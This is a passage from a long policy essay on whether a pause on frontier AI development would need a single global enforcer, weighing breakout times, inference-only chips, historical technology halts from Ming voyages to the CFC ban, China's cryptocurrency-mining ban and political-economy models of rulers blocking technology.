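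Another problem with waiting is that governments can't make researchers around the world forget a published method, although they can find and dismantle hidden chips later, with difficulty. Barnett therefore rates algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

### Breakout time

No enforcement system prevents every violation, so a pause needs enough warning to stop one that has begun. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used this idea. Its limits on enrichment were meant to keep Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb, which would give other governments time to respond. A pause on AI needs

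breakout time > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

If a government expelled the inspectors from data centres with 100,000 H100s, it could complete the forbidden training run from the earlier example in 4.8 months at 40% of peak speed. If algorithms improved threefold a year, the same run would take seven weeks after one year and five days after three. The real breakout time would be longer, since the government would also need data, engineers and probably several attempts. But it would keep shrinking as algorithms improved, even if nobody bought another chip.

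This is a second way time could strengthen the case for a single enforcer. Over several months, a coalition can compare intelligence, argue about it and impose sanctions. It can't do much of that in five days, and an authority that needs nobody's consent could act sooner. But the coalition could decide on its response in advance. Under Plan A, chips would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. If that software resisted tampering, two rivals could respond as fast as a world government.

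Members could also lengthen the breakout time itself by keeping fewer chips, or by replacing them with chips that are no good for training.

### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed such a replacement in a working paper. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make "inference-only" chips, which run finished models efficiently but can't practically train new ones. Existing chips would be monitored until their owners had replaced them. People could keep using AI throughout, and some training chips might remain in internationally governed centres for declared research.

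Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday say in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that this could sustain a pause for a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. A government that left the agreement would first have to restart producing training chips, so its breakout time would be much longer than if it had a stockpile.

At least one chip of roughly this kind already exists. According to *Hardwired*, the Toronto company Taalas permanently builds the weights of a finished model into its HC1 chip. The model is small, with eight billion weights, and the impressive speeds reported for it come from the company's own tests. The chip also has room for add-ons that adjust the model's behaviour, so its behaviour isn't completely fixed. Such chips haven't been very attractive commercially because companies replace their best models so often, but a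 pause would remove that problem.

The proposal assumes that the United States and China both want to pause as long as each can check on the other. Governments would need a thorough count of existing chips, strict monitoring of chip factories, and rules to stop the current AI companies from exploiting a monopoly. The tools for checking how people use existing chips are unfinished. Fithian told Nautilus that imposing a pause on a superpower would be much harder than having it agree to one. His co-author Wesley Holliday thinks political willingness may be the hardest part. The plan doesn't need a single enforcer, but it offers little help if either government is unwilling.

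Fithian argues that cheating would be hard because it would take so much hardware. OpenAI probably needed more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, one of today's frontier models, and he says all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. But if the number of chips needed fell threefold each year, a run of the same length would take about 400 chips after five years and two after ten. It would still take 10,000 chips after ten years only if algorithms improved by no more than 26% a year. Holding the pause for the promised decade therefore depends on slowing research as well as changing the chips. A very good count of old chips would also help, since a cheater could train only on chips the count missed.

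The other serious objection is that people could still use the permitted chips to advance AI. Holliday says these chips would prevent AI systems from improving themselves by training successors, and it is true that successors could not be trained on them. But Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could make rapid progress on algorithms just by running. It could work out better training methods on inference-only chips, and someone could apply them on a few hidden training chips. The designers could reduce this danger by making chips that run only approved models and not approving any that are good at AI research. But that might rule out some of today's most useful models, and keeping AI's benefits was much of the plan's appeal.

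The AI Futures Project also suggests making companies use all their computing power for inference, but only as a stopgap until better rules are ready. That seems enough for a pause of a few months. A government that wanted a ten-year pause would have to add the new chips, the count of old ones and the limits on research.

### Would a long pause need a police state?

Nora Belrose and Matthew Barnett fear that a long pause would lead to something like a global police state. They warn that research could move to countries with looser rules, and that better algorithms could eventually make dangerous AI possible on a personal computer, so governments would have to watch everyone who owned one. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he wants strong evidence first.

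Jeffrey Heninger, who has studied technologies that societies chose not to pursue, replies in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that ordinary regulation has stopped progress in single industries before. In the United States, no nuclear power plant begun after 1978 opened until 2023, because regulators kept adding requirements until new plants became uneconomical. (Heninger admits that the dates are slightly unfair, because one plant begun in 1973 opened in 2016.) The rest of the economy kept growing, though he suggests that someone told in 1978 about the coming halt might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a dictatorship. Countries that still build reactors mostly use designs from before 1970.

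Heninger also doubts that research moves abroad easily. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities that have the right mix of skills, money and law. If regulation stifles it there, it often doesn't reappear elsewhere. During the Covid pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective because the best medical research was still in the West.

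Heninger's cases resemble AI only in part. A nuclear plant is enormous and expensive, and American regulators only had to make it unprofitable. Other countries could keep building plants without undoing the American halt, whereas a single superintelligence anywhere would defeat an AI pause. His other examples include human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. A company that ran such a trial secretly would struggle to use the results to get its vaccine approved, but a secret AI system could be useful without anyone's approval.

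Biological weapons are a closer match, because a state can work on them in secret and may hope for a military advantage. The Soviet Union signed treaties against developing them and then kept developing them. Once AI has become cheap, human gene editing is a closer match. One researcher in China went ahead with it and the authorities arrested him only afterwards, which could be too late with superintelligence.

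Heninger acknowledges that AI differs from his cases. People can do AI research remotely and copy the finished system as software, and it may be extraordinarily profitable. He answers that laws can still apply to researchers where they live, that most proposed rules concern hardware, and that politicians can't tell whether the promised profits are real or just hype. That last answer is weaker now than when he wrote it in 2023, because AI companies have much more to show.

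His best argument is that progress on algorithms would slow dramatically during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries and researchers would have fewer large models to test their ideas on. The old reactor designs still in use suggest that a field can nearly stop when people no longer expect to profit from it. But AI would need an extreme slowdown. His cases mostly lasted about 50 years, and in the earlier example a pause that long requires progress to fall from at least 200% a year to 17%. It might fall that far, but nobody has tried to stop research that so many people can do with so little equipment.

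For at least the first few years, enforcement could look much like existing regulation. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compares Plan A's chip rules to American rules for addictive medicines such as Xanax. Those rules require factories and buyers to register with the government and submit to inspections, which annoys doctors and patients but hasn't created a dictatorship. He guesses that chip prices would rise by a few percent. An H100 AI chip costs about $40,000, so ordinary laptops don't contain anything like one. He says Plan A would clearly restrict freedom in one way, by stopping companies from training new models whose weights anyone could download.

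Alexander's reassurance about home computers is less durable. He cites Plan A's estimate that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers, too many for anyone to use secretly. Plan A includes limiting sales or redesigning chips as options if production of consumer hardware were heading for twice its present level. But better algorithms could create the same problem without any new hardware. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the share needed to train the same model would fall below 0.05% in five years. One reader of Astral Codex Ten worries that manufacturers would design chips just under any legal limit and that regulators would keep widening the rules in response.

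Intrusive enforcement and a single enforcer are separate issues, though the objection tends to combine them. One world authority could inspect only a few dozen factories and data centres, while a hundred independent governments could each read their citizens' messages. The two coincide only late in a pause, when small groups can afford to build dangerous AI. Every state would then have to police its own territory, and someone would have to deal with states that couldn't or wouldn't. Slowing research and starting the pause before anyone has trained a dangerous model both delay that stage.

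Even then, a pause might depend more on persuasion than on force. Matthew Barnett grants that existing institutions might maintain a pause for 50 years but thinks that 1,000 years would require something more drastic. Heninger doubts that a police state would do better even over 1,000 years. Any institution that lasts that long has to persuade each new generation that it is worth keeping. If a police state's own elite stopped believing in it, the state would collapse and the pause would end.

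## Technologies that were halted, and who halted them

No one has ever governed the whole world, so nobody can check how well a world authority would stop a technology. Past halts are still evidence about step 3, the claim that only a single enforcer can make a pause hold. The closest historical cases to a single enforcer are rulers who stopped something throughout a large country where nobody could overrule them. Rival states with no ruler above them have also held back from technologies. Step 3 would be much more believable if their attempts had almost always failed.

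### Rulers nobody could overrule

Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming emperors of China sent seven enormous fleets to Southeast Asia, India and East Africa. Then the court stopped the voyages, largely because officials thought they wasted money, and nobody else in China could continue them on that scale. Jeffrey Heninger suggests in *Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* that this delayed colonialism worldwide by about 50 years, though he isn't sure that colonialism counts as a technology. But the decision bound only China. Portuguese ships reached India in 1498, and European states went on to build overseas empires.

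Japan is the more famous example. Matchlock guns spread quickly there after 1543, while warlords were fighting for control of the country. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, argued that after 1637 the Japanese abandoned guns for more than two centuries and went back to swords. Kirkus Reviews (1979) called this the one time in history anyone had successfully turned back the clock.

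Japanese historians reject Perrin's account of Japan giving up guns. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that it has little support in the archives, although English-language writers on gun control still repeat it. In 1588 the ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi ordered villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly wanted swords, because carrying one marked a man as a warrior. A list of weapons confiscated in Kaga province includes 1,073 swords, 1,540 short swords and 160 spears, but no guns.

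Villagers went on using guns to hunt and to protect their crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, the number they owned rose from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, years when Perrin thought the country was giving guns up. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. Historians estimate that 150,000 to 200,000 guns were in circulation in Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers who governed from 1603 to 1867.

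Japan's production of new guns did decline. Gunsmiths in the city of Sakai made 3,883 in 1653 but about 500 a year by around 1700, or fewer than 50 by one count. The shogunate required its approval for sales, and it paid some gunsmiths even when they made nothing so that they wouldn't look for other customers. But demand had fallen too. After a rebellion in 1637–38, Japan had no serious war for more than two centuries, so its lords had little reason to want better guns.

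Japan is therefore weak evidence that a single ruler can abolish a technology, but better evidence that one can end an arms race, because unification ended the wars that had made guns so valuable. This may be a stronger argument for a single enforcer than the one people usually take from Perrin, since a government needs much less policing to stop something that nobody urgently wants. But the peace didn't extend to foreigners, and the American warships that arrived in 1853 carried far better guns than Japan had.

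In both countries, the halt lasted until outsiders who had never agreed to it arrived. A world authority would leave no such outsiders, but neither would an agreement among all capable states.

### Did Europe's divisions keep it innovating?

The history of Europe seems to support step 3 as an opposite case. A European thinker whose ruler banned his work could often move to another ruler's territory. *The Fractured-Land Hypothesis* (Fernández-Villaverde, Koyama and colleagues, 2023) reports the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that this political division created a competitive market for ideas, which made the Industrial Revolution possible. The historian Walter Scheidel adds that division prevented anyone from shutting innovation down, while military competition pushed states to improve their institutions. China's emperors could discourage unwelcome ideas across the whole country, partly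 through the civil service examinations that decided who joined the elite.

If that is right, dividing power makes technology hard to stop, and a pause would require reuniting some of that power. But the evidence is less direct than it first appears, because Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues tested why Europe stayed divided, not how the division affected innovation. They divided a map of the world into hexagons, gave each its actual terrain and farmland, and simulated wars between small states. China tended to unite and Europe didn't. Either the location of the mountains or the location of the best farmland was enough on its own to produce this difference.

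Critics such as the economist Philip Hoffman object that China is more mountainous than Europe. More than 33% of China's traditional farming regions lie above 1,000 metres, compared with about 6% of Europe. This is a good objection to a simple explanation based on mountains, but it also concerns the causes of division and does not affect Mokyr and Scheidel's argument.

The link between political division and innovation also has problems. Southeast Asia was split into many small, fragile states and had no industrial revolution. Neither did China during its long periods of division, and gunpowder and woodblock printing both appeared there under the Tang dynasty, which ruled a large empire. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues partly address this by suggesting that the key was having medium-sized states, and that central rule suited a pre-industrial economy better than one on the edge of a scientific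 revolution. But because there was only one Industrial Revolution, it is hard to tell which of Europe's many peculiarities caused it.

Even if Mokyr and Scheidel are right, their argument applies mainly to rulers who want different things. Europe's kings disagreed about which ideas were dangerous and often welcomed one another's exiles. They had no reason to sign a treaty against printing. The argument is a serious warning about a pause that only one country wants. It is less relevant to a technology that several rivals fear at once, and the twentieth century is a better guide to that case.

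### Rivals who held back

In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under an international authority (the Baruch Plan), but the Soviet Union refused. States had to limit nuclear weapons without one, and did better than many people expected. Governments have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. About ten countries have the bomb today, far fewer than could build it. Heninger argues that the most advanced work hasn't moved to countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea seem to have weapons similar to American and Soviet ones of the 1940s and 1950s.

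An AI pause that worked only this well would fail, as Yudkowsky and Soares warn, and the nuclear record gives a rough idea of how soon. Since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, four more states have built a nuclear explosive: India, South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. That is about one every 14 years. If states broke an AI pause at the same steady rate, the chance that it would survive for t years would be

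e^(−t/14)

or 70% for five years, 49% for ten and 24% for 20. Four cases are far too few for a precise estimate, and three of the four countries weren't members of the treaty when they built their weapons. But the calculation gives a sense of what one of the more successful efforts at restraint would achieve if the world could afford no exceptions. It would be quite useful for a short pause and a poor bet for a long one.

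The nuclear powers also left some weapons unbuilt. The physicist Edward Teller planned a 10-gigaton bomb, about 670,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, but nobody built it. The most powerful bomb ever exploded was tested in 1961. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", radioactive material meant to poison an area, even though an attempt to ban it by treaty had failed. Rivals can evidently go without a weapon, even with no agreement, when they see little use for it.

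Biological weapons are a much worse precedent. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits states from developing or stockpiling them but provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and the Russian government didn't admit the truth until 1992.

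The Biological Weapons Convention did some good. No country now openly has a biological weapons programme, and most governments seem to have decided that such weapons are more trouble than they are worth. But the Soviet Union hid an enormous violation for almost two decades while its rivals were spying on it intensively. If the treaty had banned superintelligence instead, it would have failed almost immediately.

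States had much less reason to cheat on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The most important were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators and spray cans. Companies could develop substitutes at a tolerable cost, members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and richer members helped poorer ones pay for the switch. Every country in the United Nations eventually joined.

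*Efficacy of AI Activism* estimates that protest accounted for 5 to 25% of the influence behind national CFC bans in the late 1970s, and 1 to 10% of that behind the stricter international rules from 1990. These figures can only be informed guesses, because nobody can observe what would have happened without the protests.

This treaty was also violated. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the discovery. Scientists could detect the violation because CFCs accumulate in the air, where anyone with the right instruments can measure them. The delay in detecting it did limited damage because the ozone layer can recover from a few years of extra emissions.

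Many countries ban editing human embryos to produce children with altered genes, but no global treaty does. A small laboratory can do the work. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sent him to prison. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive, and that they hold back without explicitly coordinating. One reason may be that scientists still can't promise that the children would be healthy, and a government would have to wait about 20 years for any advantage, whereas AI offers a quicker return.

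| What people halted | Who decided | Who could have carried on | How valuable it seemed | How visible a breach was | How long the halt held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming treasure voyages | The Chinese court | Foreign states, and European ones did | Prestige and some trade, at great cost | Very visible | For good in China, but Europeans reached India within 65 years |
| Gun development in Japan | The shogunate and local lords | Foreign states, which did | High in war, low in peace | Fairly visible in licensed workshops, less so in villages | About two centuries, and only partly |
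| The spread of nuclear weapons | Each government, most of them under a treaty | Dozens of states | Very high for a threatened state | Tests obvious, secret plants less so | Since 1970, with four new nuclear states |
| Biological weapons | Each government, most of them under a treaty | Dozens of states | Doubtful for most armies | Very hard to see | The Soviet Union broke the treaty from the start |
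| CFCs | Governments, by treaty | Any country with a chemical industry | Moderate, since substitutes existed | Total emissions measurable, single factories hard to find | Since the late 1980s, with one large known breach |
| Children from edited embryos | Scientists and national governments | Many laboratories | Uncertain and a generation away | Hard to see unless someone announces it | One known breach, in 2018 |

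With so few cases, any pattern could be a coincidence, but the number of independent decision-makers explains less about whether a halt held than step 3 suggests. Dozens of governments could have kept making CFCs, and nearly all stopped. How much a cheat stood to gain and how soon others would notice seem to matter more. States broke the halts on nuclear and biological weapons when they thought their security depended on it and believed they could hide the work or withstand the consequences.

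Scientists organized the closest thing to a pause. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, because they feared creating dangerous microbes. The following year, at a conference in Asilomar, California, researchers agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume and kept some experiments off limits. No state had to force them, but the field was small, the delay lasted only months, and nobody expected a country to gain control of the world by ignoring the halt.

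### Valuable technologies that people passed up

Weapons give a government obvious reasons to fear its rivals. AI also promises large profits, so profitable technologies that people declined to use might be the more useful comparison. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm that would mostly fall on others.

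AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three cases that the group has investigated. The first is geoengineering, here meaning cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, which AI Impacts values at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. The second is nuclear power, which could have saved some countries $1–10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year. The third is deliberately infecting volunteers to test vaccines, which might have been worth $1–10 trillion and saved 100,000 to a million lives in the Covid pandemic. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, but even the lowest are large, and no single authority held back any of the three technologies worldwide.

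Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, thinks social norms were a major reason technologies were halted. A drug company that infected volunteers with Covid in defiance of medical ethics, for example, might have lost its standing in medicine and possibly gone out of business. Regulators also had an incentive to withhold approval, because people blame officials for approving something that goes wrong but rarely for keeping something useful off the market. In an extreme example from Grace, American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

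A norm can be fragile when it depends on a few respected people. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* reports that before 2006, climate scientists observed a taboo on publishing about geoengineering, and only one or two papers appeared each year. It reports that after Paul Crutzen, an eminent atmospheric scientist, published one, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years. Opponents have still blocked outdoor experiments, so the technology remains mostly untested, and critics cite the lack of testing as a reason not to allow tests.

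Nuclear power plants became cheaper as companies built more of them, until about 1970. Then regulation and public opposition reduced construction, engineers had fewer chances to learn, and costs rose, which reduced construction further. A pause on AI might also sustain itself this way if companies learn mainly by selling their systems. Korzekwa is very unsure that they do, because a laboratory might be able to get most of the way to dangerous AI without releasing anything.

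Korzekwa also has a more basic doubt about all three cases. A technology can be worth trillions to the world without being worth much to any particular company. Cleaner air from nuclear power benefits everyone who breathes it, but the plant's owner can't charge them for it. The financial incentive that people resisted may therefore have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. AI companies can charge for what they make, and investors clearly believe this. Korzekwa mentioned Microsoft's $10 billion investment in OpenAI in 2023, and companies have spent far more since.

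Pause advocates sometimes overlook this difference. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that every American state requires hairdressers to pass a licensing exam, and says it would be absurd to regulate so much and leave superintelligence alone. This fairly answers people who think governments can't restrain any industry. But hairdressing doesn't help a country defeat its rivals, and supporters of step 3 already agree that a state can regulate businesses within its own borders.

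### Which cases people count

No one can tell from these lists how often restraint works. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching for examples of temptation that people had resisted. This is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it selects for successes. If 100 attempts to stop a technology had produced ten successes, a researcher looking for successes might find all ten and never hear of most of the failures.

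But successful restraint may also be more common than it looks. Most people know about the hydrogen bomb, but few have heard of cancelled weapons such as nuclear-powered cruise missiles, or of the weather control that the United States tried in Vietnam before treaties ended it. When people do hear of an abandoned project, they often assume it could never have worked.

Some abandoned projects were hopeless, however. Nuclear-powered aircraft lost support partly because they cost so much. Technologies can also stall when nobody is resisting them. Grace notes that Alexander Fleming saw mould killing bacteria in 1928 but that nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939. She takes such delays as evidence that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people think. The delays are also a reason not to count every slow technology as a case of restraint.

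Secrecy also makes the record less reliable, which matters most for step 3. In 1978, a list of successful bans might have included the one on biological weapons, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating. A hidden programme looks like compliance until someone defects or something leaks, so today's list may contain undiscovered violations. The known violations were also all survivable. The world has never had to enforce a ban under which a single breach might kill everyone, so past successes can't show that such a ban would hold.

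### How AI compares

At present, frontier AI shares several features with technologies that rivals have managed to limit. Training a model takes rare equipment from a few suppliers, much as making a nuclear bomb takes enriched uranium. Most of the best researchers work in a small number of places. Heninger argues that it is much easier to stop people from inventing something than from copying it, which favours acting before superintelligence exists. A president who approves a risky AI project could also die from it, whereas people who release CFCs mostly harm strangers.

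In other ways AI is more like the technologies that people failed to halt. Korzekwa points out that an inspector can recognise a nuclear power station early in its construction, but a data centre training a forbidden model may look just like one updating a search engine. Governments have found it easier to drop projects that needed many years of spending before they produced anything useful, whereas AI companies can sell each new model along the way. The field is also far too large to be restrained by a taboo among a few hundred scientists, and thousands of people have already built careers in it. As training becomes cheaper, AI will become less like uranium enrichment and more like biological weapons research, which the Soviet Union hid successfully.

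The record doesn't support the strong version of step 3. Rivals have limited dangerous and valuable technologies for decades without a higher authority over them, and Grace is right that coordination rarely requires anything like a world government. The record does support a narrower worry: when a technology was very attractive and easy to hide, at least one state usually went ahead, and a pause on superintelligence might fail if even one did. A single enforcer is one possible solution. Another is better detection, which would have helped more against the Soviet programme than a stronger treaty council that couldn't see into the laboratories.

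The appeal of superintelligence depends on what leaders believe about it. Grace observes that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, because almost everyone can see it would be bad for them. If every leader thought superintelligence would kill its makers, states might leave it alone, as they did death dust, with little need for enforcement. But a government that expects to control superintelligence will see it as something like a nuclear weapon that also earns money, and no past agreement has kept every state away from anything that tempting.

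## How state capacity and political culture shape the willingness to halt a technology

A government may fail to stop dangerous AI research because it can't find the people doing it, or because it doesn't want to stop them. A single enforcer could send inspectors to help a willing government that lacked the means, but it would have to coerce a capable government that didn't want a pause.

### Deciding and carrying out decisions

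Michael Mann (1984), in *The autonomous power of the state*, distinguishes two senses in which a state can be powerful. Despotic power is the range of actions a ruling elite can take without routinely negotiating with groups outside the state. Infrastructural power is the state's capacity to reach into society and carry out its decisions across its territory. A Chinese emperor could in principle do as he liked with any subject, but he had trouble reaching those far away. A modern democratic government can't execute its critics at will, but it can tax almost everyone's income at source, which no state could do before about 1850.

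Mann combines the two kinds of power into four types of state. The last column applies them to a ban on AI research.

| Despotic power | Infrastructural power | Mann's type and examples | What would happen to a ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Feudal: medieval European kingdoms | The ruler would need local lords to agree to it and enforce it |
| High | Low | Imperial: ancient Rome | The ruler could announce it but would struggle to find violators |
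| Low | High | Bureaucratic: capitalist democracies | The state could enforce it once powerful groups accepted it |
| High | High | Authoritarian: roughly, the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany | The ruler could impose it, and could also secretly ignore it |

A pause depends at least as much on infrastructural power as on despotic power, which is what people usually have in mind when they think a dictatorship can stop anything. The two don't always rise together. Mann thinks the Soviet Union and Nazi Germany probably gave up some infrastructural power in exchange for despotic power, since neither mobilised its society for the Second World War as fully as democratic Britain did.

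Democracies have a different weakness. In Mann's account, they are strong against individuals and small groups but feeble against dominant ones, and AI companies are becoming a dominant group. *Mann, war, and cyberspace* (2018) describes infrastructural power in America as reciprocal, because the channels through which the state reaches into society also let firms influence the state. Governments also increasingly depend on AI companies. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that in May 2026 the US Department of Defense announced agreements with eight technology firms to use their AI on its classified networks. An American government that wanted a pause would have to impose it on companies its own military relied on.

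The US government can still act quickly when it wants to. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreigners, including its own foreign employees, from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company responded by withdrawing both models from all customers. The order was meant to keep finished models from foreigners and did not restrict training. But a government that can do this without a new law probably has the means to halt a large training run at home.

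### China's ban on cryptocurrency mining

In June 2021 the Chinese government tried to stop a whole computing industry within its borders by banning Bitcoin mining. Miners run machines that make enormous numbers of guesses at a mathematical puzzle, and whoever solves it earns new coins. Their combined speed, called the hashrate, is often given in exahashes per second (EH/s). One EH/s is a billion billion guesses per second.

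The bitcoin mining industry was already leaving China. *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that the country's share of the world's hashrate fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021. CoinDesk's *China Can't Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) gives later monthly figures from the same Cambridge University research centre.

| Month | China's reported share of world mining |
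|---|---|
| April 2021 | 46% |
| June 2021 (the ban) | 34.3% |
| July and August 2021 | 0.0% |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

The zero is almost certainly wrong. The figures come from mining pools (groups of miners who share their earnings), which record where their members appear to connect from. The pools that supplied the data covered only about 37% of the network. Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) points out that nobody could have built so many hidden sites in the month before September. Many miners probably never stopped, but hid behind foreign internet addresses during the crackdown until they grew confident enough to use Chinese ones again. Some ran small, scattered operations on electricity from outside the public grid.

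The ban greatly reduced mining in China, but mining grew after it reappeared, from 30.5 EH/s in September 2021 to about 40 EH/s in January 2022. The centre's figures imply a world total of about 188 EH/s in January, of which China had 21.1%. Mining therefore rose 30% in four months while it was illegal. That brought it close to its level in June 2021, though the peak earlier that spring was probably about twice as high.

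China's ban also failed to reduce Bitcoin mining worldwide for long. The global hashrate fell to 57 EH/s on June 27, 2021, but recovered to 194 EH/s by December 21, almost its level before the ban. Many Chinese miners had moved their machines abroad, especially to Kazakhstan, and American mining was growing quickly. Bitcoinist's *Bitcoin Hash Still Concentrated As Top 3 Nations Control 65%* (2026) cites an industry estimate that China still ranks third, with 12% of the hashrate. That would be about 114 EH/s, nearly three times China's January 2022 figure, although newer machines are much more efficient and the estimate comes from a different source.

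This is a discouraging precedent for policing computation, because a government with enormous despotic power and a large police force couldn't eliminate an activity that uses bulky machines and a lot of electricity. But nobody outside the government knows how hard it tried. A ban meant to save energy or limit financial risk can succeed even if a fifth of the world's cryptocurrency mining continues, so officials had little reason to hunt for every machine, though they would have much more if they thought one hidden site might kill them.

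Frontier AI training is also harder to scatter than cryptocurrency mining. Each mining machine can work almost alone, so its owner can put it in a shed next to a small dam. Chips training a frontier model have to exchange huge amounts of data, so companies put them in the same building or connect a few large buildings. If engineers learned to train frontier models efficiently on small groups of chips far apart, an AI ban would face much the same problem as the mining ban. MIRI's draft agreement would therefore restrict research on such methods.

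### When rulers block a technology

A government that can stop a technology may still want it, but some nineteenth-century governments kept out railways and factories that would have increased their own tax revenue. In *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson argue that these rulers were afraid of losing power, because industry enriched rival groups and brought discontented workers together in cities. Under Nicholas I, who ruled from 1825 to 1855, Russia built very few railways, and his finance minister complained that they encouraged "frequent and useless travel".

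In their model, a new technology costs nothing and multiplies the country's output by α. The ruler taxes output but gets nothing after losing power. A ruler therefore allows the technology when

α × (chance of keeping power after allowing it) ≥ chance of keeping power after blocking it

In the 2002 version, Acemoglu and Robinson set the first chance at ½ + μ and the second at ½ + γμ − (α − 1), and keep both between 0 and 1. Here μ measures how entrenched the ruler is, and γ measures how much stronger that advantage is if nothing changes. They subtract α − 1 because people who miss out on growth become more eager to replace the ruler. Suppose the technology raises output by 20%, so α is 1.2, and γ is 5.

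| Ruler | Keeps power after allowing it | Keeps power after blocking it | Expected payoff from allowing and blocking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easily replaced (μ = 0) | 50% | 30% | 0.60 and 0.30 | Allow |
| Insecure (μ = 0.1) | 60% | 80% | 0.72 and 0.80 | Block |
| Entrenched (μ = 0.5) | 100% | 100% | 1.20 and 1.00 | Allow |

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that rulers block a technology only when they are moderately secure in power. Rulers who are easily replaced need growth to stay popular, and entrenched rulers have nothing to fear from the technology. Among nineteenth-century rulers, they class those of the United States as easily replaced, those of Russia and Austria-Hungary as moderately secure, and those of Britain as entrenched.

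A foreign rival can change the insecure ruler's decision. Suppose a stronger country may invade, and the ruler has an 80% chance of escaping conquest after allowing the technology but only a 67% chance after blocking it. The payoffs become 0.72 × 0.80, or about 0.58, for allowing it and 0.80 × 0.67, or about 0.54, for blocking it, so the ruler now allows it. Russia similarly changed its attitude to railways after losing the Crimean War in 1856, and Japan's rulers turned to industry after American warships arrived.

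This seems to favour a single enforcer, because a power without rivals wouldn't fear falling behind. The insecure ruler in the example blocks the technology as soon as the foreign threat disappears. But a world government that nobody could remove would be more like the entrenched ruler, who allows the technology even without a rival. On this model, the ruler most likely to halt AI faces no foreign threat but fears being overthrown at home, and it would be worrying to depend on a world government that insecure.

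The model also leaves out the main reason for an AI pause, because its technology is dangerous only to the ruler. Suppose the technology also has a chance x of killing everybody, including the ruler. An entrenched ruler without rivals would allow it when (1 − x) × 1.2 ≥ 1, which means accepting a risk of up to 17%. Adding the foreign threat from the example raises the limit to 31%. Rivalry can therefore make a secure ruler accept nearly twice as much risk, which is close to what supporters of a single enforcer fear.

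Having a rival makes almost no difference to the risk a ruler would accept if the expected gains are very large. If the ruler thought AI would multiply output by ten, the highest acceptable risk of death would be 90% without a rival and 93% with one. In practice, most rulers wouldn't take a 90% risk of death to become ten times richer, and a ruler without rivals could wait for the technology to become safer. But someone who expected enormous gains might still gamble without a race. The ruler's beliefs about the danger can then matter more than whether the ruler has rivals.

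AI might also help rulers stay in power. A railway could bring revolutionaries to the capital, but AI could watch for them, write propaganda and perhaps replace soldiers who might refuse orders. In the model, that would remove an insecure ruler's reason to block AI.

The historical support for the model is suggestive, but it depends on judging after the fact how secure a ruler felt. Acemoglu and Robinson count the Russian tsar as insecure although he was an absolute monarch. They say much the same about the Ottoman sultans, and Selim III, whom opponents of his reforms deposed in 1807, is a good example. But unless someone can measure insecurity before a ruler decides, almost any decision will seem to fit the model. It would be hard to use it to predict what Beijing or Washington will do about AI.

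### Political culture

Governments with similar wealth, expertise and power to enforce their laws often make different decisions about the same technology. In *Designs on Nature* (2005), Sheila Jasanoff compared how the United States, Britain and Germany dealt with biotechnology and found that officials disagreed about what they were regulating. Americans mostly asked whether the finished product, such as a genetically modified tomato, was more dangerous than an ordinary one. The British treated genetic modification as a process that might need its own rules. Germans also asked what sort of state and society would be promoting it, partly because of what the Nazis had done in the name of biology.

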